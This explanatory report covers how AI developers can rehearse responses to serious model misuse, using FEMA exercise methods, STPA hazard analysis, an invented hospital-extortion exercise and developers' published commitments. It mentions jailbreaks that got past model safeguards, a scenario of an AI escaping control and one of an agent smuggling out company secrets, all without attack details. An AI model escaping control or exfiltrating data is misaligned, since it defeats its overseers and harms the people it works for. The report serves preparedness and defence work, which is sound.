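# Emergency exercises for AI developers: how they test the response to serious misuse of a model

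## What a misuse emergency demands of an AI developer, and what an exercise can test

In an emergency exercise, people work through an invented crisis to test whether their plans, authority and communications would work in a real one. Hospitals, airports and nuclear plants have run these exercises for decades. The idea is newer among companies that build advanced AI models. These models have become good enough at tasks such as finding weaknesses in software that someone could use them to do serious damage.

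An AI developer, the company that trains a model and controls access to it, would rehearse its response to a misuse emergency. This is a fast-moving situation in which people are using the model to cause, or come close to causing, serious harm, and the developer has hours to act. For example, a criminal group might find a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help its developer has trained or set it to refuse, and use it to write attack code aimed at hospitals. The model would still be working normally, and almost everyone else using it would be doing honest work.

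A product outage is simpler than a misuse emergency because everyone wants the service restored. In a misuse emergency, people are using a working service to do harm, so the remedy usually makes the product worse for some users. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which let a thief run a copy) differs from both because the developer has lost control of the copy before anyone misuses it. When a model acts on its own, against the wishes of the people running it, there may be no customer to ban.

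*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), an early study of how the US federal government would cope with AI emergencies, describes a separate scenario for each of three kinds of emergency. In the first, an AI system escapes control while speeding up AI research. In the second, a foreign power steals a model's weights. In the third, the misuse scenario, users get around a released model's safeguards to make biological weapons. Real events may combine these cases, since a thief can go on to misuse a stolen model, but responders still need to know early which case they are dealing with because each requires different tools.

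### What a developer can do, and what it costs

A developer that runs its model on its own servers and lets customers use it over the internet keeps considerable control over how they use it. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposed response framework for AI developers, sorts these controls by what they restrict, from individual users up to the availability of the whole model. The table draws on that list and adds two measures, preserving evidence and warning people, which restrict nothing but matter just as much in an emergency.

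| Action | What the developer does | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban accounts | Blocks the people or groups behind the misuse | Attackers open new accounts; people who reach the model through another company's app are hard to identify |
| Admit only approved customers | Shuts out everyone who is not on a list | Honest users lose service; an attacker may break into an approved account |
| Limit requests | Caps how much a user or an application can ask for | Slows a large automated campaign, but hardly hinders someone who needs a single answer |
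| Tighten filters | Sets automated checks to block more requests and answers | Blocks more harmless work too |
| Switch a topic to a weaker model | Sends risky requests to a model that can do less | Honest specialists get worse help; pointless if the weaker model can do the same harm |
| Withdraw the model | Cuts off all access | Breaks products built on the model, and can endanger people where essential services depend on it |
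| Preserve logs | Keeps prompts, answers and account records as evidence | Holds customers' private material for longer; takes staff time in the middle of a crisis |
| Warn victims and authorities | Tells them what the developer has seen | An early warning may be wrong; a public one may alert the attackers |

An emergency response can cut off legitimate users, as happened in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Researchers at Amazon found a way past its safeguards, and on June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national. The order arrived at 5:21pm without details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and the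 less restricted Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans. Fable 5 came back on July 1.

A research finding, not a known attack, triggered the response, so this was not a misuse emergency in the full sense. It called for the same response measures, though, and one of them turned out to be unavailable. The government had asked for a partial restriction, but a developer that cannot tell the two groups of users apart can only carry out such an order by shutting down access for everyone.

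The repair also had a drawback. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and answers, to recognise the reported technique. The classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. For a few weeks, that is probably better than no service at all, though programmers who work full-time on defensive security may disagree.

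Developers can reduce some of this disruption by preparing in advance. *Deployment Corrections* recommends that they agree on fallbacks, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff, with customers in safety-critical work, and write the possibility of a restriction into their contracts. In one of its examples, evidence that someone is using a model to design a dangerous new pathogen triggers an emergency meeting. The developer then lets only safety-critical customers keep the current model and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has dealt with the exploit. The plan is sensible in principle, but it assumes that someone has an up-to-date list of safety-critical customers, that the older model is ready to handle the load, and that the people at the meeting know which of them has the authority to approve the restriction.

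All the restrictions in the table are applied between the user and the model, on machines the developer controls. They don't work for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because users can run it on their own hardware. They can also train out its safeguards, and the developer gets no logs of what they do. Wasil and colleagues note that nobody can "unrelease" weights, so their advice for such cases is almost entirely about prevention. The developer can still issue warnings, but because it no longer sees the prompts, it may have little idea whom to warn or about what.

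Open weights can also limit the options of a developer that has kept its own model secure. *Deployment Corrections* imagines a company whose filters fail because attackers are using a rival's leaked model to find ways around them. The company considers keeping the service open for approved customers, but the attackers could use the leaked model to break into those customers' accounts, so it withdraws its model entirely.

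### Why nobody controls the whole response

Even if all of a developer's response measures work, it sees only part of the event. Its logs may show a user asking for attack code, but not whether anyone ran the code, or against whom. The victim sees locked files or a failing network and may not know that an AI model was involved, let alone which one. A government may have intelligence about the group responsible, and it can seize equipment, make arrests or order a company to act, but it doesn't see the prompts or the damage unless somebody tells it. Other parties are involved too, such as the cloud companies that host models and the businesses that build products on them. Rival developers also matter, because a banned attacker can move to another model.

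In another scenario in *Deployment Corrections*, a developer learns from investigative journalists that agents built on its model are running a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. It seems quite plausible that a developer would learn of such a campaign from outsiders, because abuse spread over many accounts can look ordinary when each account is viewed alone.

In the research agenda *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) distinguish what each party may have to do. The provider of a model may revoke access, restrict what its agents can do or return to an earlier version. A company that has built the model into its own product may need to disable that product and call the provider. An organisation under attack needs help detecting the attack, finding out who is behind it and dealing with the police. None of these parties can give orders to all the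 others. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues more generally that no single actor has authority across all the domains a crisis would touch, and that without preparation the actors would have their first critical conversations with each other during the crisis.

Two parties can look at the same evidence and disagree about how serious it is. US officials had worried that Anthropic's Mythos model could expose weaknesses in critical infrastructure such as the financial system. *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after US blocks access to foreigners* (Irish Times, 2026) reports the company's reply that a narrow potential jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic later reported that, in its own tests, weaker models, including competitors', could find the same software flaws. The company had an interest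 in that result because it wanted its product back, although the government did lift its order.

The underlying problem, which will come up again, was that the industry had no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it serves, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A shared score would not settle who decides, but it would at least let a company and a ministry argue about the same number.

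### How prepared the field is

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues examined where a warning might get stuck on its way through the US government. They divided preparedness into detection, escalation and response. An employee at an AI company might notice a danger but have no duty, or no channel, to report it. A government staffer who received the report might not know which senior official to send it to, and that official might not understand why it was alarming. Even if the warning reached the top, there might be no plan for responding. Their ten recommendations included written plans, with triggers and the phone numbers of the right people, and regular drills to check that the system worked. Because they reasoned from imagined scenarios, the failures they identified were plausible but had not yet been observed.

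Some of the missing channels now exist. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists the new reporting deadlines. California gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will require reports of safety incidents within 72 hours from January 2027, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models allows two days for the most serious disruptions of critical infrastructure. But these deadlines don't ensure that anyone can act on a report. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warns against confusing reporting with response in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It defines incident response as the real-time work of containing an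 incident, limiting the harm and recovering, and it recommends building that capacity alongside any duty to report.

Zhang and colleagues also show how an older system of emergency management fits AI. China's Emergency Response Law divides an emergency into four phases, and a Chinese standards committee has adopted them for AI services:

- prevention and preparedness, in which developers set danger thresholds and open channels to the authorities;
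- monitoring and early warning, in which they test models and watch for suspicious requests;
- response and rescue, in which they repair what they can, suspend or restrict the model and report the incident;
- recovery and reconstruction, in which they investigate without blame and rewrite their procedures.

Zhang and colleagues treat regular tabletop exercises (guided discussions of a crisis, in which nobody touches real systems) as part of recovery. The exercises replay past incidents and near misses so that staff remember them. That is a good use for them, but a company's first incident is a late point at which to start holding exercises. Wasil and colleagues proposed drills that check the plan before an emergency. Zhang and colleagues focus mainly on prevention, which they compare to making buildings fire-resistant, as opposed to adding fire escapes.

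That preference runs through the whole field, and Mengesha offers an economic explanation. Everyone benefits a little from the capacity to respond, but the company that pays for standby staff or commits itself to slowing down bears the full cost, so each company has reason to leave it to others. He proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies file in advance how they intend to respond to specified scenarios. Each filing would name the trigger, the action and the resources behind it, and the scenarios would be updated after drills and real incidents. The registry would reveal incompatible plans at little cost. Because a filing only states what an organisation intends to do, someone still has to find out whether it can do it.

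Recent assessments agree that preparation for AI incidents still needs much work. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a warning from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that governments were underprepared for a major AI incident in the next one to three years. Gekker and colleagues call current response practices "fragmented and sometimes improvised", with established procedures for a data leak but few for attacks specific to AI. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, also finds the proposed measures fragmented, and says a response must support, among other things, preserving evidence, falling back to manual operation and coordinating with suppliers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) predicts that advanced AI will cause some incidents even with safeguards in place,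 and notes gaps in putting response plans into practice. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked response frameworks and playbooks third among all priorities for cost-effectiveness, but outside the top ten for importance, below work such as deterring states from stealing models.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that 16 had fairly stable arrangements for spotting and monitoring AI risks. Only about 40% had such arrangements for responding to an incident and learning from it, and seven had them for cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises. The assessors relied on public information up to the end of August 2026, so they would have missed any secret arrangements. Because the last measure combines three activities, a country could count among the seven without having joined an exercise.

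### The kinds of exercise, and what each can show

The cheapest kind of rehearsal is a tabletop exercise, in which participants say what they would do as the organisers reveal a crisis piece by piece. This is good at exposing disagreements and holes in a plan. If Anthropic's staff had talked through an order to bar all foreign nationals beforehand, an engineer could have pointed out within minutes that the company had no way to identify them. Participants can also say that they would revoke an account, but a discussion can't show whether the tool for doing so works or how long it takes to use.

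A drill tests a single procedure by carrying it out. The organisers might send an alert to the engineer on duty and time how long a test account takes to lose access. In more ambitious exercises, the crisis team uses its actual phones, dashboards and approval forms while actors play the customers and the ministry. In a full live exercise, staff carry out the whole response with real tools and alerts under controlled conditions. This can reveal problems such as an expired permission or a message that reached the wrong inbox. Participants in a no-notice exercise do not know in advance when it will begin, so the organisers can also check whether staff can be reached on a Sunday.

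Live exercises cost far more, and a mistake can cut off paying customers. A company is unlikely to withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of people just to test whether it can, so it would have to practise on a copy or a small share of its traffic, and could only guess at the effect on everyone who depends on the model. No exercise fully reproduces an attacker who keeps adapting, or the commercial pressure of the real decision, since an executive who orders the model withdrawn in an exercise gives up no revenue.

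Emergency exercises differ from the tests that AI developers already run on their models, though the two are easy to confuse. The World Internet Conference defines safety evaluation as assessing a system's capabilities, vulnerabilities and potential impacts, and red-teaming as people actively looking for its weaknesses and for opportunities to misuse it. Both test the model. An emergency exercise can assume that the model's safeguards have failed and test the people and procedures that come next. The word "exercise" doesn't always mark this difference, because government AI institutes have called a round of model evaluations a "joint testing exercise". A developer can do very well at one kind of test and badly at the other. For example, someone may find a jailbreak before criminals do, but their report may not reach a person who can act on it the same day.

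Model tests can still supply good material for exercises, because participants find it harder to dismiss a scenario based on a known weakness. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* applies a safety engineering method that traces how control over a system can break down, and suggests that companies share the resulting scenarios with governments for use in tabletop exercises.

### Command, information policy and speed

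One of the three main things an exercise on a misuse emergency tests is command, meaning who decides. Some organisations name an incident commander, who directs the response until formally relieved, but naming one does not settle whether that person may withdraw a product at night without calling the chief executive. Gekker and colleagues want exercises to clarify this authority to take disruptive steps.

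Information policy sets out who tells what to whom, and when. A developer may have to report to a regulator, warn a victim and explain the incident to customers while it is still unsure what happened. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a deadline that assumes a finished investigation will produce premature and unreliable reports. An exercise can make participants write the first message with many of the facts missing, as they would have to in a real emergency.

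Speed is the time from the first signal to an effective restriction, including the time people spend looking for one another. Some decisions have to be made faster than humans can make them. *Deployment Corrections* gives the example of an answer that explains how to design a new pathogen, which an automatic filter has to stop before it reaches the user. Engineers can test such a filter without an exercise, which leaves exercises to test the slower decisions that need judgement. For these, the fastest answer is not always the best one, since a team that withdraws its model within ten minutes may cut off a hospital that relies on it.

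## How an exercise is built, from its objective to the list of repairs

AI developers can design exercises with a method that emergency services already use. The standard guide in the United States is the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), a handbook from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) that businesses can use as well as fire departments and city governments. It replaced a 2013 edition, and FEMA reviews it every six years or as needed, so a new edition may come soon. The method was still in use in June 2026, when a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, proposed to extend the reporting forms that go with it. FEMA expects 471 responses a year from state, local and tribal governments, each taking about 31 hours on average.

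In the handbook's process, planners decide what they want to test before they invent a crisis, and how to judge the players before the exercise starts. Planners who begin with the scenario because it is the enjoyable part may find afterwards that they cannot tell whether the players did well.

### A decision to test, and an objective that someone can fail

The best starting point for a developer is an urgent, costly decision that more than one person might believe is theirs to make, such as whether to restrict a model for every customer. FEMA directs planners to their risk assessments, existing plans, and reports on past exercises and real incidents. Anthropic's staff could draw on the Fable 5 shutdown.

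The planners then turn the decision into an objective, which FEMA wants to be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. In its example, the staff of the fictional Central City must alert the public to a chemical spill within 15 minutes of first hearing of it, using the city's notification system and following the communications annex of its emergency plan. The city would fail, for example, if the alert went out after 20 minutes, or if an official posted it on social media because nobody could log in to the notification system.

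"Achievable" should mean that a well-prepared team could do the task, because a team learns very little from an exercise it is certain to pass.

FEMA has planners set both the size of a task and its time limit. Its template target is to contain chemical releases from a stated number of sites within a stated time. Planners can easily overlook size when the work happens on a screen. An engineer who can ban one account in two minutes may need a whole afternoon to ban 40, some of which reach the model through other companies' apps.

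The objective largely determines the kind of exercise. FEMA places a functional exercise, in which staff work in real time but only pretend to move people and equipment, between a tabletop and a full live exercise. A developer's engineers could, for example, apply a restriction to a copy of the service that no customer uses.

### Who plays and who runs it

The players respond to the crisis. Controllers release the news and keep the exercise on course, while evaluators watch and take notes. Controllers also play the people and organizations in the scenario that aren't taking part. In a misuse emergency, these could include a hospital, a ministry, a journalist and a rival company, so a few controllers may have many calls to handle.

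The planners, whom FEMA calls trusted agents, normally don't play because they know what is coming. FEMA lets a short-staffed organisation use the same person as planner and player, with a warning not to reveal what is coming. Even so, a small developer should at least keep its incident commander out of the planning. FEMA also recommends a written agreement on how far each outside organisation will take part, so that the planners know beforehand if, for example, a cloud company might agree to answer the phone but not to do anything on its systems.

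*Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain* (Hays and White, 2024) lists the usual players in a security tabletop: the incident commander, engineers, lawyers, communications staff, human resources, a senior leader who can make high-stakes decisions, and someone from the help desk. The help desk belongs there because a victim with no other number will probably call it first. A developer would add the staff who watch for abuse, the engineers who can change the model's filters, and whoever knows which customers run safety-critical services.

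Getting these people together is expensive. Hays and White write that an outside firm typically costs $30,000 to $50,000, and they cite planning material from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that suggests at least three months of preparation. The developer may replace the model in the scenario before the exercise takes place. FEMA allows no major changes at or after the final planning meeting, so planners should make model names and version numbers easy to swap.

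Hays and White propose a cheaper supplement, the "micro-tabletop", in which a language model runs a short exercise every week for one engineer or a small team. *AgentBnB* (2025) describes a similar browser game, which its designers tested on a few people playing alone. This may well keep an engineer in practice, but someone playing alone can't discover misunderstandings between teams, such as the lawyers and the engineers each thinking the other was calling the hospital.

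### Finding scenarios through hazard analysis

A scenario has to be plausible and challenging, and it must give players a real chance to meet the objective or miss it. Planners write down the hidden facts, which FEMA calls the ground truth, so that the actors playing the hospital and the journalist don't contradict each other. Most planners base the plot on past incidents and on what their experts can imagine. Hazard analysis can add cases that neither source would supply.

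For this, AI researchers have borrowed a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that its use on frontier AI began only recently. STPA starts from the idea that an accident can happen even when every part works as designed. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give the example of a car ferry system in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the ferries moved, the devices disabled the cars, and although nothing had broken, nobody could unload the ferries until enough tow trucks arrived.

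An analyst using STPA first lists the losses that matter and the conditions that could lead to them. The analyst then draws a diagram of who controls what, showing the orders each controller can give and the information that comes back. Next, the analyst examines how each order could lead to harm. If the order is "restrict the model", the commander might fail to give it during an attack, or give it when the suspicious users are honest security testers. The order might come too late, or in the wrong sequence, so that engineers delete accounts before saving the logs. The commander might also lift the restriction before it has stopped the attack. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) identifies errors of timing and duration as especially hard to overcome where AI works faster than the people controlling it.

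Finally, the analyst asks why each of these things would happen. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026), a workshop by an MIT researcher and two Google employees, uses the example of an on-call engineer who should return a faulty service to its previous version. It divides the possible explanations for what goes wrong into four classes, and exercise designers can easily turn each class into a problem for the players to handle.

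| What goes wrong | Workshop example | A version for a misuse exercise |
|---|---|---|
| The signal is correct, but the person doesn't act | The engineer sees errors but, with no complaints from customers, assumes that nobody is affected | The commander sees a burst of suspicious requests but waits because no victim has come forward |
| The signal is missing or misleading | Monitoring covers the wrong part of the service | The attackers work through a partner's app, so their requests look like one customer's |
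| The order never reaches the system | A freeze blocks all changes | Managers have frozen the filters before a product launch |
| The order arrives but has no effect | A second engineer has to approve the change | The only available approver is on a plane |

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* describes another scenario that would adapt well to a misuse exercise. A security team notices an AI agent trying to smuggle out company secrets but delays the shutdown, because research managers want to finish urgent work and the security staff lack the authority to overrule them. In the exercise, the head of sales could call the commander and ask to delay the shutdown by two hours.

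The evidence for STPA comes largely from people who teach or use it. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison it found all the causes that older methods found, and many more. Thomas and colleagues say that Google used it to find seven critical design flaws with 26 hours of engineers' time. In an article for USENIX, a computing association, Google's reliability engineers say they adopted it because some losses, such as privacy breaches, must never happen, even if they are rare and quickly fixed. These are good reasons to use STPA on a design, but they aren't evidence that it produces better exercises than an experienced responder with a good memory would write. It should at least help planners who keep basing exercises on the last incident.

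### Leaving out the attack

A scenario about misuse could itself help someone misuse a model. Dozens of people receive it, some of them outside the company, and a lost copy could expose a working jailbreak if the appendix contains one. FEMA tells planners to mark sensitive papers, restrict who receives them and separate classified from unclassified material in the control rooms. These rules help, but it is safest to leave attack methods out of the scenario.

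The players usually don't need the text of a jailbreak. A commander deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know how often the jailbreak works and how it would score on a severity scale like the one Anthropic has drafted. Planners can write "produces working attack code in about one attempt in ten" and ask an expert who has seen comparable jailbreaks whether the figure is believable.

Engineers in a live exercise need something to act on. The planners can give them a harmless stand-in, such as a nonsense phrase that the test system treats as the jailbreak, and the engineers then have to find it in the logs and block it. This tests whether they have the right permissions and can change the filter in time. It doesn't test whether they could build a filter that catches a real jailbreak and all its variants, which is harder and needs a separate technical test held in private.

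The report on the exercise needs similar protection, because an extortion gang would be more interested in learning that nobody can change the filters on a Sunday than in most jailbreaks.

### Timing the injects and preparing the evaluators

Controllers advance the scenario with injects, which are pieces of news or requests that they give players at set times to force a decision. FEMA has planners record each inject in a master list with its time, sender, recipient, wording, expected response and the objective it serves. The list also includes contingency injects, which controllers release only if players miss something that the rest of the exercise depends on. If players get ahead of the timetable, controllers note the time and do not intervene.

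The pace of an exercise depends on what the planners want to test. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (2026) studied training in which teams had about 90 minutes to deal with several incidents at once. That pressure suits a test of how teams set priorities. A team deciding for the first time who may withdraw a model probably needs longer gaps between events, so that the loudest person doesn't settle the question.

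Controllers can withhold evidence until a player asks for it, as in some tabletops that Hays and White describe. A player might say, "I'd look at the last 48 hours of firewall logs," and the facilitator would then describe what the logs contain. If nobody asks, that evidence stays hidden, and the evaluators learn something about how the team investigates.

The evaluators prepare their questions from the objective and the written plan. FEMA's basic questions are what happened, what should have happened under the plan, and what difference it made. To answer them, the evaluators need to record times and observable actions. A note such as "the lawyer learned of the hospital's call at 09:52, from the journalist" gives someone reading it a month later more to investigate than "communication was good". FEMA wants evaluators to record these observations without blaming individuals, which also makes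 players more willing to admit that they were guessing.

On the day of the exercise, the controllers test the communications, brief everyone and mark every message as part of an exercise. They also need a plan for stopping, because a real attack could begin during the exercise and staff might mistake the alert for part of it. The developer should agree with staff on a phrase that always means "this one is real".

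### A constructed example: extortion attacks on hospitals

The following exercise is invented, as are its people, companies and results. A developer called Ostrand wants to know whether it can restrict its model quickly without shutting out customers who depend on it. Its plan gives the incident commander the authority to do this without consulting the chief executive. The planners choose a functional exercise on a copy of the service and write one objective:

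*Within 45 minutes of a hospital's first call, the incident commander orders a restriction and engineers apply it on all three routes by which customers reach the model, without cutting off any customer on the safety-critical list.*

According to the ground truth, an extortion gang has found a jailbreak and is making about 200 attempts an hour, one in ten of which produces usable attack code. The gang controls 31 of the 40 accounts that Ostrand's monitoring will flag. The other nine belong to a security firm that hospitals have hired to test their defences, and its requests look very similar to the gang's. The players know none of this at the start.

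| Time and inject | Decision it forces | Who should take it | What the evaluator records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00. Monitoring flags a cluster of 40 accounts that send similar requests | Declare an incident, or treat this as routine abuse | The abuse analyst on duty | When the analyst declares an incident; whether staff save the logs before they ban anyone |
| 09:15. A hospital's IT manager calls the help desk about locked patient records and a ransom note | Whether to restrict the model before the connection is certain, and how widely | The incident commander | When the call reaches the commander; the restriction, the evidence for it and when it takes effect |
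| 09:40. A journalist has the ransom note and asks whether Ostrand's model helped the attackers | Confirm, decline to comment or ask for time | The head of communications, using facts the commander has approved | Whether staff knew each statement to be true; whether the hospital hears before the public does |
| 10:10. An official nobody knows emails from a government agency to demand all logs for the 40 accounts within an hour | Whether the demand is genuine, and what Ostrand must or may hand over | The chief lawyer | Whether someone calls the agency back on a known number; whether the security firm's data goes out with the gang's |
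| 10:35. A customer reports that the same jailbreak works on a rival's model | Whether to warn the rival now, and in how much detail | The head of security | How long it takes to reach a person there; whether anyone sends the jailbreak by ordinary email |
| 11:20. The suspicious requests almost stop, and the hospital's investigators find new attack code from an open-weight model | Whether to end the emergency, and what to do without control of the model | The incident commander | Whether the team mistakes quiet logs for success; whom it warns; what has to be true before it lifts the restriction |

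The designers deliberately schedule the journalist's question within the 45 minutes, because a commander who spends that time editing a press statement is delaying the restriction. The agency's demand comes after the deadline, so nobody can blame the lawyers for a late restriction. At 200 attempts an hour, the full 45 minutes allow another 150 attempts and about 15 usable pieces of attack code. The evaluators can therefore describe a delay by the amount of attack code it allowed, which an executive will remember.

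The planners also prepare for players who don't act as expected. If the help desk hasn't passed on the hospital's call by 09:35, the hospital's chief executive will call Ostrand's. This lets the exercise continue, but the evaluators still record that the help desk failed to pass on the first call. If the players withdraw the model altogether, an ambulance service will call to say that its dispatch software has stopped working.

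Suppose that Ostrand runs the exercise on 3 March, and the restriction takes effect at 10:22, 22 minutes late. The evaluators' timeline shows three delays. The hospital's call stayed with the help desk for 19 minutes, the commander then took 17 minutes to decide on a tighter filter, and the engineers waited another 31 minutes for a second person to approve the change. In the debrief straight after the exercise, several players blame the commander for dithering, although the commander's delay was the shortest of the three.

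### From the debrief to the repairs

FEMA separates the players' debrief, which it calls a hotwash, from a meeting where controllers and evaluators compare notes. The evaluators then reconstruct who did what and when before they look for causes. This order would have helped in the Ostrand case, where the players had an explanation before anyone had a timeline. To find the causes, the evaluators ask why something happened, then ask what explains each answer. The engineers waited because the system required a second approval. They couldn't get one because only three employees were authorized to give it, and the duty rota wasn't planned around that.

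The after-action report sets out what happened, what went well and what needs to change. FEMA has the participants review a draft together and agree on an owner and a deadline for each repair. The organisation then tracks each repair until it is complete. FEMA's sample repair is rather weak, though. In it, confusion about roles has hampered Central City's response to chemical spills, so the city will hold a seminar. The deadlines cover planning the seminar and identifying whom to invite, so the city could meet both without reducing the confusion.

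A better repair comes with a test of whether it worked. Ostrand's list might look like this:

| Repair | Owner | Due | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put calls from hospitals and emergency services straight through to the duty phone | Head of customer support | 17 March | A test call at a random hour reaches the duty phone within 5 minutes |
| Schedule two engineers with approval rights for every shift | Head of platform engineering | 31 March | Engineers apply a test filter within 10 minutes on a weekend |
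| Exchange round-the-clock contacts with rival developers | Head of security | 30 April | A person answers at every number |

If the first two repairs pass their tests and the commander takes 17 minutes again, the total falls from 67 minutes to 32, well within the objective. The next exercise can test whether it does.

### Faults in the design

Many weak scenarios open with a sentence such as "Criminals are using a jailbreak in your model to attack hospitals." This lets the players skip what may be the hardest part, which is realising that there is an emergency. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) proposes a tabletop exercise about online manipulation campaigns that starts with an ambiguous trigger instead. At each stage, the players list alternative explanations, say how confident they are and state what evidence would change their assessment.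 Ostrand's analyst could do the same at 09:00. If the analyst says that a call to the security firm would settle whose accounts these are, the evaluator can watch whether anyone makes the call.

Busy executives often send deputies. This is understandable, since Hays and White observe that in some organisations it is nearly impossible to find a time when everyone can attend, but sending a deputy can ruin a test of authority. The deputy says, "I'd take that to the chief executive," the facilitator assumes the chief executive agrees, and the exercise moves on with its main question unanswered. Having the executive available by phone for the crucial half hour would be enough to avoid this. If the plan says the deputy decides at night, the deputy is the right player and has to decide.

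Some objectives are impossible to fail. The classic example is "raise awareness," and FEMA's handbook lists "enhance general awareness" among the goals for participants in a tabletop. That aim is reasonable when a company is introducing a new plan to its staff, but it doesn't work as a test objective because anyone who pays attention will meet it. A planner who wants staff to know the reporting rules could instead give the duty lawyer 20 minutes to name every agency that Ostrand must notify and the deadline for each, using only the written plan.

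Planners may be tempted to design an exercise, wrongly, so that the plan always works in the end. FEMA's method can encourage this if planners apply it carelessly. Its handbook describes the list of injects as a way to ensure that all objectives are met, and contingency injects are meant to bring players back on track. Controllers do need to make sure that the players face every decision, but they can easily go further and drop hints until somebody gets it right, especially when the person who wrote the plan is in the room. Hays and White take the better view that an exercise succeeds even if the response fails completely, because the organisation has found something to repair.

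One precaution is to fix the consequences of a late or wrong decision in advance, so that controllers can't soften them during the exercise. Another is to include at least one order that has no effect and one problem that the players can't solve. At 11:20, for example, Ostrand can't stop the gang from using an open-weight model, and the controllers should not write in an arrest.

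## What AI developers have promised to rehearse, and what they are known to have done

Real AI developers have publicly promised to hold exercises like Ostrand's, but they have published very little about any they have held. The promises still matter because they show which emergencies the companies thought they should practise for, and because outsiders can hold a company to a promise it has published. At least one of these promises no longer appears in the policy that contained it.

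### Anthropic's readiness clause

Anthropic made the clearest promise in the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a set of voluntary rules, first published in 2023, for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Under the heading "Readiness", the policy says: "We will run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios." The same item commits the company to writing procedures for pausing training when a model reaches a danger threshold, and for responding to security incidents involving model weights and to severe jailbreaks or vulnerabilities in models already in use. The jailbreak procedures would include restricting access in emergencies that the company could not deal with any other way.

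The jailbreak scenario is effectively a misuse emergency, though it isn't called one. Rehearsing it would also have been good preparation for June 2026, when a jailbreak finding led to the shutdown of Fable 5.

However, the promise doesn't specify how often Anthropic must hold exercises or what kind, and it doesn't require Anthropic to report the results to anyone, so a single hour of discussion would arguably satisfy it. Under the same policy, though, Anthropic would commission an outside review about once a year of whether it had kept its main procedural commitments, and the reviewer could have asked for the date of the last exercise.

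The 2025 policy also gives some idea of what staff would have had to practise. If a model turned out to need stronger safeguards than Anthropic could provide at once, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve temporary measures. These might include blocking some answers, sending questions on a risky subject to a weaker model or making monitoring more sensitive. If several measures were safe enough, the company would choose the one that changed least for customers. If none was, it would replace the model with a less capable one, a step it expected to need only rarely.

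Anthropic wrote this procedure for cases where a model's abilities have outgrown its safeguards, which a company would normally discover through its own testing. In a misuse emergency, the same two executives might have to compare the same measures in the middle of the night while on the phone with a hospital, and an exercise could show whether they can.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, no longer includes the readiness item. It lists eight governance commitments, such as keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer and protecting employees who report breaches, but nothing in the document concerns exercises. Anthropic probably removed the item in February 2026, with version 3.0. The change log describes that version only as a "comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers elsewhere for a summary.

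This doesn't show that Anthropic has abandoned the promise or the exercises. The company now deals with legal requirements in separate documents, including the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to meet California's new transparency law. Anthropic says this framework covers how it responds to safety incidents. A commitment to exercises would fit there, or in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, where the company now sets public goals for its safeguards. Anthropic could also hold exercises without promising to.

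Still, removing the clause means that Anthropic's yearly outside review no longer covers the exercise promise, because the reviewer compares the company's conduct with the commitments in the policy. When Anthropic announced its compliance framework, it praised the Californian law for ensuring that safety practices "can't be abandoned quietly", but the law covers that framework and doesn't stop a company from rewriting its voluntary policy. If Anthropic has moved the exercise promise to another document, it could have named that document in the change log.

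### OpenAI's yearly drills

OpenAI made its promise earlier and was more specific about frequency. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) made the Preparedness team, which studied catastrophic risks, responsible for managing "safety drills". A Safety Advisory Group with members from across the company would call for the drills, with a recommended minimum of one a year. The drills were meant to build "muscle memory", so that staff would have sensible default responses to foreseeable emergencies. If OpenAI has kept to a yearly schedule, it should now be on its third drill.

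The framework also proposed to test how well the response would stand up to "the pressures of our business or our culture". This is a good aim, and an unusually frank one for a company document. A drill with that aim would need someone to play a colleague who applies such pressure, such as an impatient head of sales.

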